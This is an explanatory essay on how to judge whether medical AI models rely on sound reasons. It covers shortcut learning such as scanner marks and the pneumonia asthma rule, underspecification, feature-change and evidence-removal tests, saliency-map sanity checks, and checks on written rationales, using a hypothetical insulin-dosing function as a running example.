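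For the insulin function, a hospital group could combine early testing with monitoring. Ten hospitals could first run it without acting on its recommendations and collect 2,995 doses in six days, enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 if specialists found no errors. Nurses could then begin to use it, with a pharmacist reviewing every dose before injection until the group had about 30,000 cases, which would take another two months. This would give patients some protection while the group gathered evidence, and the group could switch to random sampling afterwards. The second stage would take about 750 hours of pharmacists' time at each hospital, which is reasonable for insulin but would be excessive for flu reminders.

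## Why good procedure and high accuracy can hide unsound reasons

A hospital group that checks 2,995 insulin doses and finds no errors has strong evidence about the doses, but it still doesn't know how the function arrives at them. A careful audit of the training records won't settle that either. The argument has five steps:

1. An outcome check covers only a model's outputs on a set of test cases.
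2. Different internal rules can give the same outputs on all of those cases.
3. A good test result therefore can't show which of those rules the model follows.
4. A procedural check covers neither the outputs nor the rule.
5. A model can therefore pass both checks while its rule remains unknown.

Suppose every patient on the diabetic woman's ward has high glucose readings and patients elsewhere have normal ones. A function that raises the dose when readings are high will propose the same doses as a function that raises it for everyone on that ward, including 24 units for her. Comparing doses can't distinguish the two functions until the hospital moves a patient with normal readings onto the ward. The second function would then propose an overdose for that patient, while the first would not.

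The argument doesn't show that a well-tested model probably has unsound reasons. A test eliminates every rule that gives wrong answers on the test cases, and a long test on varied patients eliminates a great many. A good auditor may also find grounds for suspicion, such as records in which all the sickest patients came from one ward, but still wouldn't know whether the model had used that fact.

### A scanner mark at two hospitals

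Suppose a company trains a model to find a lung disease on chest images from hospital A. Doctors there send most patients they suspect have the disease to a ward whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The mark appears on 95% of images from patients with the disease and 5% of images from healthy patients. A model that ignores the lungs and reads only the mark is therefore right 95% of the time.

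Hospital B has two scanners, only one of which prints the mark, and staff use whichever is free. The mark appears on half the images in each group, so the model's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients at each hospital if 100 of them have the disease.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the model flags | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
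| Healthy patients whom the model flags | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 68% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |

A larger test at hospital A gives a more precise estimate of accuracy there, but no information about accuracy at hospital B. With 200 images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at hospital A runs from about 92% to 98%. With 20,000 images, it runs from 94.7% to 95.3%.

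The company would pass the procedural checks too. It could truthfully document that the images came from a respected hospital, that experienced radiologists labelled them, that its engineers kept the test images separate from the training images, and that every user attended a course.

Hospital A's own images contain evidence of the problem. Of its 1,000 patients, 50 have the mark without the disease or the disease without the mark, and the model gets all 50 wrong. A sound model with the same overall accuracy would get 47 or 48 of them right, provided its errors were unrelated to the mark. But an evaluator will look at those 50 patients separately only if she already suspects the mark.

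The model isn't much use at hospital A either. The mark shows that a doctor already suspected the disease, so the model's predictions mostly reflect what doctors there already suspect. Epic's first sepsis model may have had the same weakness because it used antibiotic orders as an input.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a similar case, a skin cancer classifier that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. On the stored images, the ink was a good guide to the answer, perhaps better than anything visible in the lesion. In a clinic, the model is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement, so there would normally be no ink yet.

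### The asthma rule

The best-known medical example dates from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight.

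Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. A doctor would expect the opposite, and people noticed the rule because they could read it. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that rated them low-risk because of their low death rate might have recommended sending them home.

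The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned this rule too, because the pattern was in the data, but nobody saw it in a network. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) attributes the prediction to a neural network, but according to Caruana, the visible rule came from the rule-based method. Logistic regression also learned that asthma lowered risk, and the researchers could correct that mistake by changing a single weight.

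The researchers could also have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients. They decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk, and no one would discover that by reading a network. The project used models that people could understand and accepted some loss of accuracy.

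Caruana and colleagues later used a newer kind of model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model calculates a separate score for each feature, and for a few pairs of features, and adds the scores to get the patient's risk. A doctor can view each score as a graph and delete or redraw it. This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and it learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the cause is the same, since such patients may get earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had not recognised the problem with lung disease or the one with chest pain.

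A test on the project's own data could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the asthma patients in the test set had received intensive care too. Deleting the rule would, if anything, have made the model look slightly less accurate. Caruana (2017) concluded in the slides for a talk that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

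### Same training, different models

The asthma pattern was strong enough that three methods learned it. D'Amour and colleagues studied a less predictable problem, which they call underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on new cases from the same source. If developers select only by that score, which of these models they get depends on chance.

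At hospital A, this would happen if the lungs showed the disease clearly enough for a sound model to be right 95% of the time as well. The sound model and the mark-reading model would then score the same, and the company could end up with either. If a sound model could reach only 90%, training would favour the mark-reading model, and retraining on the same images would not help. D'Amour and colleagues call this second case a structural failure and include the surgical ink as an example.

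To detect underspecification, the researchers trained sets of models on the same data with the same code, changing little except their random starting values. In one experiment, ten models learned to recognise diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The researchers then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models estimated risk about equally well for each of the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one.

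Fifty classifiers of everyday photographs, again trained in the same way, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, their average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The scores on the ordinary images gave little indication of which classifiers would do best on the pixelated ones.

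Another experiment is closer to the insulin function because it used patients' records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that warns of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data on 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 scored similarly on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing of a test can reveal how worried staff were, because they test most patients' kidney function in the morning but test those who need closer monitoring at other hours too.

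On the altered records, the models became less accurate and their scores spread further apart. Of two versions that differed only in their starting values, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and most of the alerts that flipped in one did not flip in the other. Time of day isn't purely a shortcut, because kidney function varies over the day. But when the researchers trained a version without the time stamps, it did just as well on the standard test, so the model apparently didn't need them.

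An auditor who checked only procedure could not tell the ten retinal models apart, because the same people trained them on the same photographs in the same way, and their documentation would be the same. The auditor would have to approve all ten or none, even though some would work better than others in a clinic with the new camera. Likewise, if a maker retrains its insulin function with the same procedure and gets the same test score, the updated function may still rely on different features from the old one.

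The experiments don't show that any of these models harmed a patient, and some of the evidence is thin. In a similar test of ten models for skin conditions, accuracy on each skin type varied between models, but chance could easily explain the variation for all but one of the four types tested. The models also date from 2020 or earlier, so the differences may be larger or smaller in current systems. But a single test score can't distinguish between models that share it, however old they are.

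### London and the comparison with drugs

Not everyone thinks this is a reason to examine how a model works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody fully understands, and that carefully testing whether they work matters more than explaining how. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before they knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. If hospitals choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will get worse care. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, quote his conclusion that without evidence of an offsetting benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

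London also responds to the asthma case, and Theunissen and Browning quote his response. He calls the prediction "actuarially correct", because asthma patients who receive aggressive care die less often than some other patients. The prediction is correct about who will die under the usual care. But the project was meant to identify patients who could safely stay out of hospital, and for that purpose the prediction was dangerously wrong.

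Testing the model on 20 images at hospital B would be enough to catch its reliance on the scanner mark. A model that is right half the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more right, whereas a model with 95% accuracy would do so more than 99% of the time. A radiologist could check 20 images in an afternoon, so the main difficulty would be arranging access to a second hospital. At hospital A, no amount of testing for overall accuracy would catch this reliance.

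The comparison with drugs is less favourable to AI than it first appears. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas an AI model's performance can depend on which scanner a hospital uses. Evidence for a drug also normally comes from trials that compare patients who took it with patients who didn't, while much of the evidence for AI comes from stored records. An opaque model that had improved patients' health in large randomised trials at several hospitals could be trusted on much the same grounds as lithium. Few models have such evidence, judging by how few trials Abulibdeh and colleagues found.

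But understanding how a device works doesn't guarantee that it works for everyone, and London has a good case here. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood, and its design is well understood. Theunissen and Browning describe how developers tested it mostly on white people, and how researchers reported in 2020 that it often overestimates oxygen levels in people with darker skin. The researchers found this by comparing its readings with blood samples from patients of different races.

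### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more philosophical defence of opaque models. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because the system is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show reliability:

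- Tests comparing the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of how someone built it.
- A record of past successes and failures.
- The judgement of experts.

They also object to relying on a second program to explain the first. If the second program is also too complex to follow, the doctor still has no good reason to believe its explanation.

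The mark-reading model would do well on three of the four kinds of evidence at hospital A. It scores 95% in tests, it could build up years of apparent success, and the radiologists there would agree with most of its results. Robustness analysis, the fourth kind, could catch the problem if an engineer thought to crop the corners off the images and run the model again, which would take perhaps an hour. This test is also close to a reasons check, since it shows whether the result depends on something irrelevant.

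A process is reliable only under certain conditions. The model is reliable at hospital A but useless at hospital B, so a doctor at hospital B who calls it reliable is using evidence about hospital A. Durán and Jongsma recognise that reliability varies between institutions, and give the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. They also accept transparency as a sign of reliability, so they disagree less with people who want to see a model's reasons than the title of their paper suggests.

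Believing a result is different from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor might give antibiotics at once for safety's sake. Another, equally concerned about safety, might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the prediction, but its reliability doesn't determine which risk they should take.

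### Explaining the institution

Theunissen and Browning think both accuracy scores and explanations of single outputs leave out what clinicians most need. They call for an institutional explanation, an account of why the people who built and run a system deserve trust. It would cover what the designers wanted the system to do, how they worked with the clinicians who would use it, how they tested it in real conditions, and when it will be audited again. They compare this with a consent form for surgery, which reassures patients mainly because they already trust the surgeon's training, licensing and oversight.

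A Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit images. In clinics, where many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, it often worked badly or couldn't read them at all. Engineers who had spent more time in those clinics would probably have foreseen the problem.

This approach could catch the scanner mark before release. If the company's engineers spent a few days in hospital A's radiology department, a radiographer might mention that the ward scanner marks its images, and an alert engineer would see why that mattered. The visit would take some staff time. If nobody mentioned the mark, an audit at hospital B would catch it later. With 50 patients a day and an audit after three months, the hospital would already have had about 2,250 wrong results.

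An institution can only explain what it knows, though. In the example, the company honestly believes that its model reads lungs. It could write an excellent institutional explanation, and doctors at hospital B would trust the model more without having better grounds to. Price's procedural step has the same limitation.

In *Explainable machine learning practices*, Ratti and Graves (2022) develop London's position by arguing that regulators should require developers to explain how they built a tool and give reasons for each technical choice, because different designs can lead to different outcomes. This could expose some shortcuts, for example if a developer had to justify taking all its images from one hospital. But the retinal experiment shows a limit of this method. A developer can record which random starting values it used but can't give a medical reason for choosing them, even though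 they affected how the model behaved on a new camera.

Theunissen and Browning doubt that an interpretable model would have helped in the asthma case. They argue that it would have shown asthma to be an important factor but left the doctors as puzzled as before, because no single feature in the data represented aggressive treatment. They are right that someone who understood hospital practice had to supply the explanation. But people knew there was something to explain because they could read the rule, and an accuracy report would have given them no reason to ask.

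### Explanations for patients

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, asks when a clinician is justified in using the output of an opaque AI system. On what he calls the Validation View, the system only needs to have passed the established tests for medical drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced the output.

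Holm defends the Explanation View for only some decisions. Doctors often have a duty to make decisions with the patient, discussing the options in light of what the patient values. He borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts to treat cancer. If the doctor can say only that the system is very accurate, the patient doesn't learn why this treatment is likely to work better than a less drastic one, and she can hardly weigh it properly. Where no such discussion is needed, Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough.

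This argument would hold even if the system's reasons were sound, because it concerns what doctors owe to patients. Any help it gives in catching unsound reasons is a side effect. If every result came with an explanation that accurately showed what the model had used, the first radiologist to see the corner of an image highlighted would probably raise the alarm, even at hospital A. Checking the explanations would take radiologists a little time on every image. However, Holm's argument might not require an explanation for scans, since reading them involves no discussion of the patient's values. An explanation that falsely highlighted the lungs would also be worse than none.

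### The case for interpretable models

Some critics would avoid the problem by choosing models that people can understand from the start. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks hospitals shouldn't use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is equally accurate. She believes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth, especially for data with naturally meaningful features such as age or blood pressure.

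The pneumonia data support Rudin to some extent. The interpretable model that Caruana's group built in 2015 had an AUC of 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two less interpretable methods. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it practically tied with the better of those two. Images are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, although she and a co-author cite studies in which interpretable image models lost little accuracy.

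Hatherley and colleagues add that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to better health. Doctors may ignore advice they can't understand, particularly after they have seen the system make a mistake. A slightly less accurate model that they use well could help patients more, and always preferring accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how doctors behave, so London could fairly ask for trials that confirm it.

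Suppose, using invented figures, that an interpretable model is right 93% of the time at hospital B, and an opaque one is right 95% of the time if it reads the lungs but only 50% if it reads the mark. Compared with an opaque model that reads the lungs, the interpretable model would make 20 more errors per 1,000 patients, and an opaque model that reads the mark would make 450 more. Hospital B would then do better with the interpretable model if there was more than about a 4.4% chance (20 divided by 450) that the opaque one read the mark. The hospital doesn't have to take that chance if it can first test both models on its own images.

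Interpretable models also take time to inspect. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which a doctor could read in a morning. The readmission model has 4,456, which would take about 149 hours at two minutes each, so in practice a doctor would look only at the most important ones. Readers can also miss problems that are visible in the model, as the original project did with chronic lung disease and chest pain. Someone has to know enough medicine to see that a rule is wrong, and enough about the hospital to work out why it appeared.

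Blackman reviews arguments for and against explainability and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Testing at many different hospitals

Those who agree with London have a better reply than the comparison with aspirin. If a model works at enough different hospitals, its reasons may not matter, because a shortcut that fails somewhere will lower accuracy when evaluators test the model there, and one that works everywhere does no harm. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, whom Holm quotes, take roughly this view when they call for rigorous validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". Such testing would catch the scanner mark even if nobody had thought of it, which neither robustness analysis nor sorting hospital A's images can do.

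The number of hospitals then matters more than the number of patients. Suppose a shortcut works at 90% of hospitals and fails at the rest. If evaluators choose n hospitals at random, the chance that the shortcut works at all of them is 0.9ⁿ. With four hospitals, the same as the number of health systems in the second Epic study, the chance of missing the problem is 66%, and adding thousands of patients at each hospital would not change it. Reducing the chance to below 5% takes 29 hospitals. For a fault as obvious as the scanner mark, 20 images from each hospital would be enough, or 580 in total, but the company would need agreements with all 29 hospitals.

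This calculation assumes that the hospitals are a random sample. Hospitals that take part in such studies probably have research staff and good data, and they may share equipment and habits that smaller hospitals don't have. Validation covers only the variation that the evaluators sampled, and they can't easily tell what they have left out. If they knew that a model relied on the mark in the corner of the image, they could reveal the problem by testing it at a single hospital whose images don't have the mark.

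Conditions can also change everywhere at once. Theunissen and Browning report that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals predicted which patients would deteriorate using an Epic algorithm that nobody had independently tested. They think this was defensible at first, when doctors had little else to rely on. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed. Even if every hospital in the country had tested the algorithm in the first month, the results would have been weak evidence of how well it worked in the ninth.

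If every hospital sends asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, the asthma rule will predict well at all of them, and testing it on records from a thousand hospitals will only make it look more trustworthy. The rule fails when doctors begin to act on it and send those patients home, a situation that none of the records contain. A randomised trial of the model in use could have revealed this, but only through deaths among asthma patients sent home on its advice, whereas the researchers in the 1990s found the problem by reading the one-line rule.

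## Testing the model's reasons

The researchers in the pneumonia project found the asthma rule because one of their models was short enough to read. An assessor who receives an opaque insulin function has to work out its reasons indirectly. She can run it on the records of patients for whom a suspected shortcut would give the wrong dose, edit those records to see whether the dose changes, or study any explanation that comes with the dose. It makes sense to start with the first two methods, because they show what the function does. An explanation is another output and may itself be wrong.

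### Patients and hospitals without the shortcut

If the assessor suspects that the function relies on the ward, she needs patients whose ward and glucose readings suggest different doses, such as patients with normal readings on the diabetic woman's ward. She then compares their error rate with everyone else's. A large gap is good evidence of a shortcut, but such patients can be scarce. If only 2% of the ward's patients have normal readings, she will have to search about 15,000 of the ward's records to find 299 of them.

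Testing a model on patients from another hospital can help show what it relies on. In 2020 several groups reported AI models that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models by the same methods to find out what they relied on. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 gathered from journal articles and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted whether an X-ray was labelled positive.

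The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from one region of Spain. Simpler models did no better. To check whether the disease was just harder to see in the Spanish patients, the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of it, and the gap remained.

A model that does well at a new hospital may still rely on a shortcut that works in both places. For example, patients' position in the X-ray machine differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so positioning may explain some of the performance the models kept in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They warn that external validation alone may miss a model that relies on shortcuts.

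An assessor can also look for shortcuts in the training images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a program can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a model trained on those images could use the same property. COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. This check shows that a shortcut is available, though a particular model may not use it. Collecting more images doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

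### Changing one feature

If the records lack the patients a test needs, the assessor can create them by editing existing records. The first section described two such edits to the diabetic woman's record. Changing the name of her ward should not affect the dose, but changing her glucose readings should.

The ward test takes far less work than an outcome check because nobody has to know the right dose. Showing that the ward alters fewer than 1 in 10,000 doses takes 29,956 records, the same number an outcome check needs for that rate, but a computer can compare each pair of doses without a reviewer.

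DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test on the left/right markers on X-rays, because marker styles differed between their sources. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Any edit can disturb a model, so they also tried 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. These figures come from one pair of images, so they don't show how often the marker decided the answer.

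Replacing the whole image tests whether a model uses it at all. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a particular finding was present, they kept the wording fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. Some swaps reversed the correct answer and others left it the same. A perfect system would change its answer whenever the correct answer changed, and only then.

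| System | Correct answers changed, same-answer X-ray | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier (RAD-DINO) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The table leaves out two language models that received only the text of the questions. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have flipped. The other four systems used the image, but when the X-ray showed the opposite, they kept roughly half of the answers that had been correct. Each system behaved the same way on 1,380 questions from a second collection.

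Stronger models have had similar trouble. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and replaced each image with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. An assessor can also edit the text. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) pairs each medical image with a correct caption and one containing a single wrong medical term, to test whether models can detect the error.

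A model can pass a feature-change test and still use the information that was changed, if other parts of the record also carry it. The insulin function might still depend on the ward through the nurses' names or the hour of the evening blood test, so changing only the ward's name would leave the dose at 24 units. The assessor should change everything that identifies the ward at the same time. A failure can also be misleading if the altered record describes an impossible patient. If she doubles tonight's glucose reading but leaves the previous hour's readings normal, the function may treat the new reading as a faulty measurement, which could be correct.

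A dose may change in the right direction but by too much. If the readings rise slightly and the function raises the dose from 18 to 40 units, it has responded to the right feature, but the new dose could kill the patient. Only an outcome check would show that the size of the change was wrong.

### Removing the evidence

If the assessor removes the evidence the answer should rest on and the answer stays the same, something else probably produced it. For the insulin function, she would delete the recent glucose readings. A sound function should then decline to recommend a dose.

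Gu and colleagues took medical questions with text and images from NEJM and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and removed the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would get 20% of these right.

| Model | JAMA, with and without image | NEJM, with and without image | 175 image-dependent questions, with and without image |
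|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87%, 83% | 81%, 68% | 66%, 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85%, 75% | 80%, 65% | 67%, 37% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85%, 83% | 81%, 67% | 62%, 38% |
| GPT-4o | 70%, 69% | 67%, 37% | 46%, 3% |

The text of the JAMA questions often describes the patient well enough for a doctor to answer too, so the small drop there isn't damning. The last column is more worrying. The models could have memorised some of the questions, which are online, or picked up patterns in how people write them. GPT-4o scored 3% because it often refused to answer. That is arguably the best behaviour in the table, but an assessor who looked only at accuracy would have ranked it last.

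*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of image questions without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers then trained a small language model on only the text of chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same set, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital that chose its X-ray system by that score could choose a model that cannot take an X-ray as input.

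How the assessor removes the evidence also matters. Accuracy fell markedly when Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. The assessor should therefore withhold the glucose readings without telling the model, as would happen if a data link broke.

She should also compare the answers case by case, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. *JMed48k* (2026) sorts each model's answers to 2,579 Japanese medical licensing questions into four groups: right both with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. If a model is right only with the image on 300 questions and right only without it on 280, its total is just 20 higher with the image, although the image affected 580 answers.

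Deleting one part of the evidence gives a more exact test, but the result can be hard to interpret. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area of each X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three language models in the table whose answers followed the image changed 17.5–33.5% of their correct answers. They changed only 3.0–9.8% when a black box of the same size covered a far corner instead, so the marked area mattered.

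The image-only classifier changed 6.3% of its correct answers when the marked area was blacked out, although it had responded best to the swapped X-rays. It may have found signs of the disease elsewhere in the image. Similarly, if the assessor deletes tonight's glucose reading but leaves the afternoon's, an unchanged insulin dose of 24 units may still be based on good evidence. An unchanged answer counts against the function only if she has removed every source of the same information.

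In the closest published test to the insulin case, *IMCBench* (2026) removed the patient's medical history, medicines and personal details from simulated consultations about skin problems. The AI assistants' scores for handling uncertainty changed by only 0.01 on a five-point scale. *IMCBench* favours the explanation that the assistants never used this information to judge how sure to be, though they may instead have become suitably more cautious without it. An insulin function with that weakness would propose a dose just as confidently when the patient's kidney tests were missing.

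### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. Many methods for drawing one start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a single pixel changed slightly. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which gives feature i of input x the score

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here f is the model's output, x′ is an input drawn at random from a reference group, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over many draws. The method moves from the reference input towards the real one and adds up how much each feature contributes on the way.

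The same formula works for a patient's record. Suppose the insulin function adds 1.5 units for each extra mmol/L of glucose, and the reference patients average 10 mmol/L and 18 units. The diabetic woman's reading is 14 mmol/L, so glucose gets a score of 1.5 × 4, or 6 units. That accounts for the whole difference between the average dose of 18 units and her dose of 24, so the ward's score is zero.

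In the COVID-19 models, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the patients' shoulders. This gave the researchers features to test, including the shoulders, which they might never have considered otherwise. They swapped the markers, as described above. They also moved the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, which raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 700.

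An assessor can learn much less from a reassuring saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. One check replaced the network's trained values with random ones. This should change a faithful map considerably, but some popular methods produced much the same map as before. As Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring put it in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for completely untrained models. An assessor can run this check on any network whose values she can alter, and she should discard any explanation method that fails it.

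A method that passes can still miss a shortcut. Later work by Adebayo's group suggests that explanations may not expose a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. Some shortcuts also aren't confined to one part of an image. A model that relies on the sharpness of COVIDx images could produce a map centred on the lungs, because sharpness is visible there too. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin complains that such maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking".

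### The dispute over after-the-fact explanations

Heat maps are one kind of post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its answer. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" and warn against relying on them. The method usually works from the model's inputs and outputs, so it can produce a plausible explanation that fits the answer without showing how the model reached it. Rudin adds that a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original.

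Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations only approximate the model, but think they are still useful. Doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet patients and colleagues rely on them. Scientists also learn from simplified models that are, strictly speaking, false. In one experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. In another, radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heat maps.

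These are reasonable arguments for showing explanations to clinicians, at least under some conditions. They are much less useful to an assessor who wants to know whether the model's reasons are sound, because Hatherley and colleagues concede that the explanations cannot reliably detect reliance on spurious patterns. Suppose an explanation attributes the 24 units to glucose when the function used the ward. Glucose may be a good reason for that dose, but if the woman moves to another ward, the dose will change while her readings stay the same, and staff will have had no warning from the explanation. Hatherley and colleagues similarly note that when people give a justification that isn't their real reason, it can't reliably guide action.

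The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. A rough explanation can help a radiologist find a lesion even if it cannot prove that the model bases its predictions on the lungs. The assessor should use it to decide what to test next, as DeGrave's group did with its heat maps.

### Models simple enough to read

If the model is readable, the assessor doesn't need a second program to explain it. A readable insulin function might start from yesterday's dose and add or subtract units according to a short list of rules. A pharmacist who found the rule "add 2 units on ward 7" could delete it and retest the function. Reading the model is the only method here that can expose an unsuspected shortcut without relying on an approximation.

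In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) thinks opacity matters because it threatens both a model's ability to generalize to new settings and the quality of the decisions clinicians and machines make together. He compares three remedies, which are explanations, reliance on a good track record, and models designed to be interpretable, and thinks the last is the most promising.

An expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator made a more limited recommendation, that hospitals should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*). The group compared three models that predicted heart attacks from 22 facts about each of 10,000 computer-generated patients, made to resemble real ones.

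| Model | AUC | Heart attack cases flagged | Flagged patients who were heart attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 78% | 46% |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 83% | 83% |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 75% | 43% |

The neural network, the least readable of the three models, did worst. That supports the view that an opaque network has no automatic advantage on data that fit in a table, although a better-designed network might have done better and the patients weren't real. But the random forest isn't readable in practice either, because it combines the votes of more decision trees than anyone could read. Logistic regression, which a doctor can read, had almost as high an AUC as the forest, but more than half of its alarms were false, compared with about one in six for the forest. A hospital would have to decide whether being able to read the model was worth that many extra false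 alarms.

A readable rule can also look sounder than it is. "Add 2 units if staff measured glucose more than six times today" seems medical, but nurses on one ward may measure more often because it has more staff. So the pharmacist should run the feature-change tests on a readable function too, though she will have a much better idea of which features to change.

### Written rationales

A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, such as "24 units of insulin because the last three evening readings were above 14". To test this, the assessor lowers those three readings and asks again. If the dose stays at 24, the readings didn't affect it. She then restores them and changes the patient's ward. If the dose changes but the new rationale still cites only glucose, the model has left out a factor that affected the dose. A rationale that passes both tests cites a real influence on this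 dose, though it may omit others.

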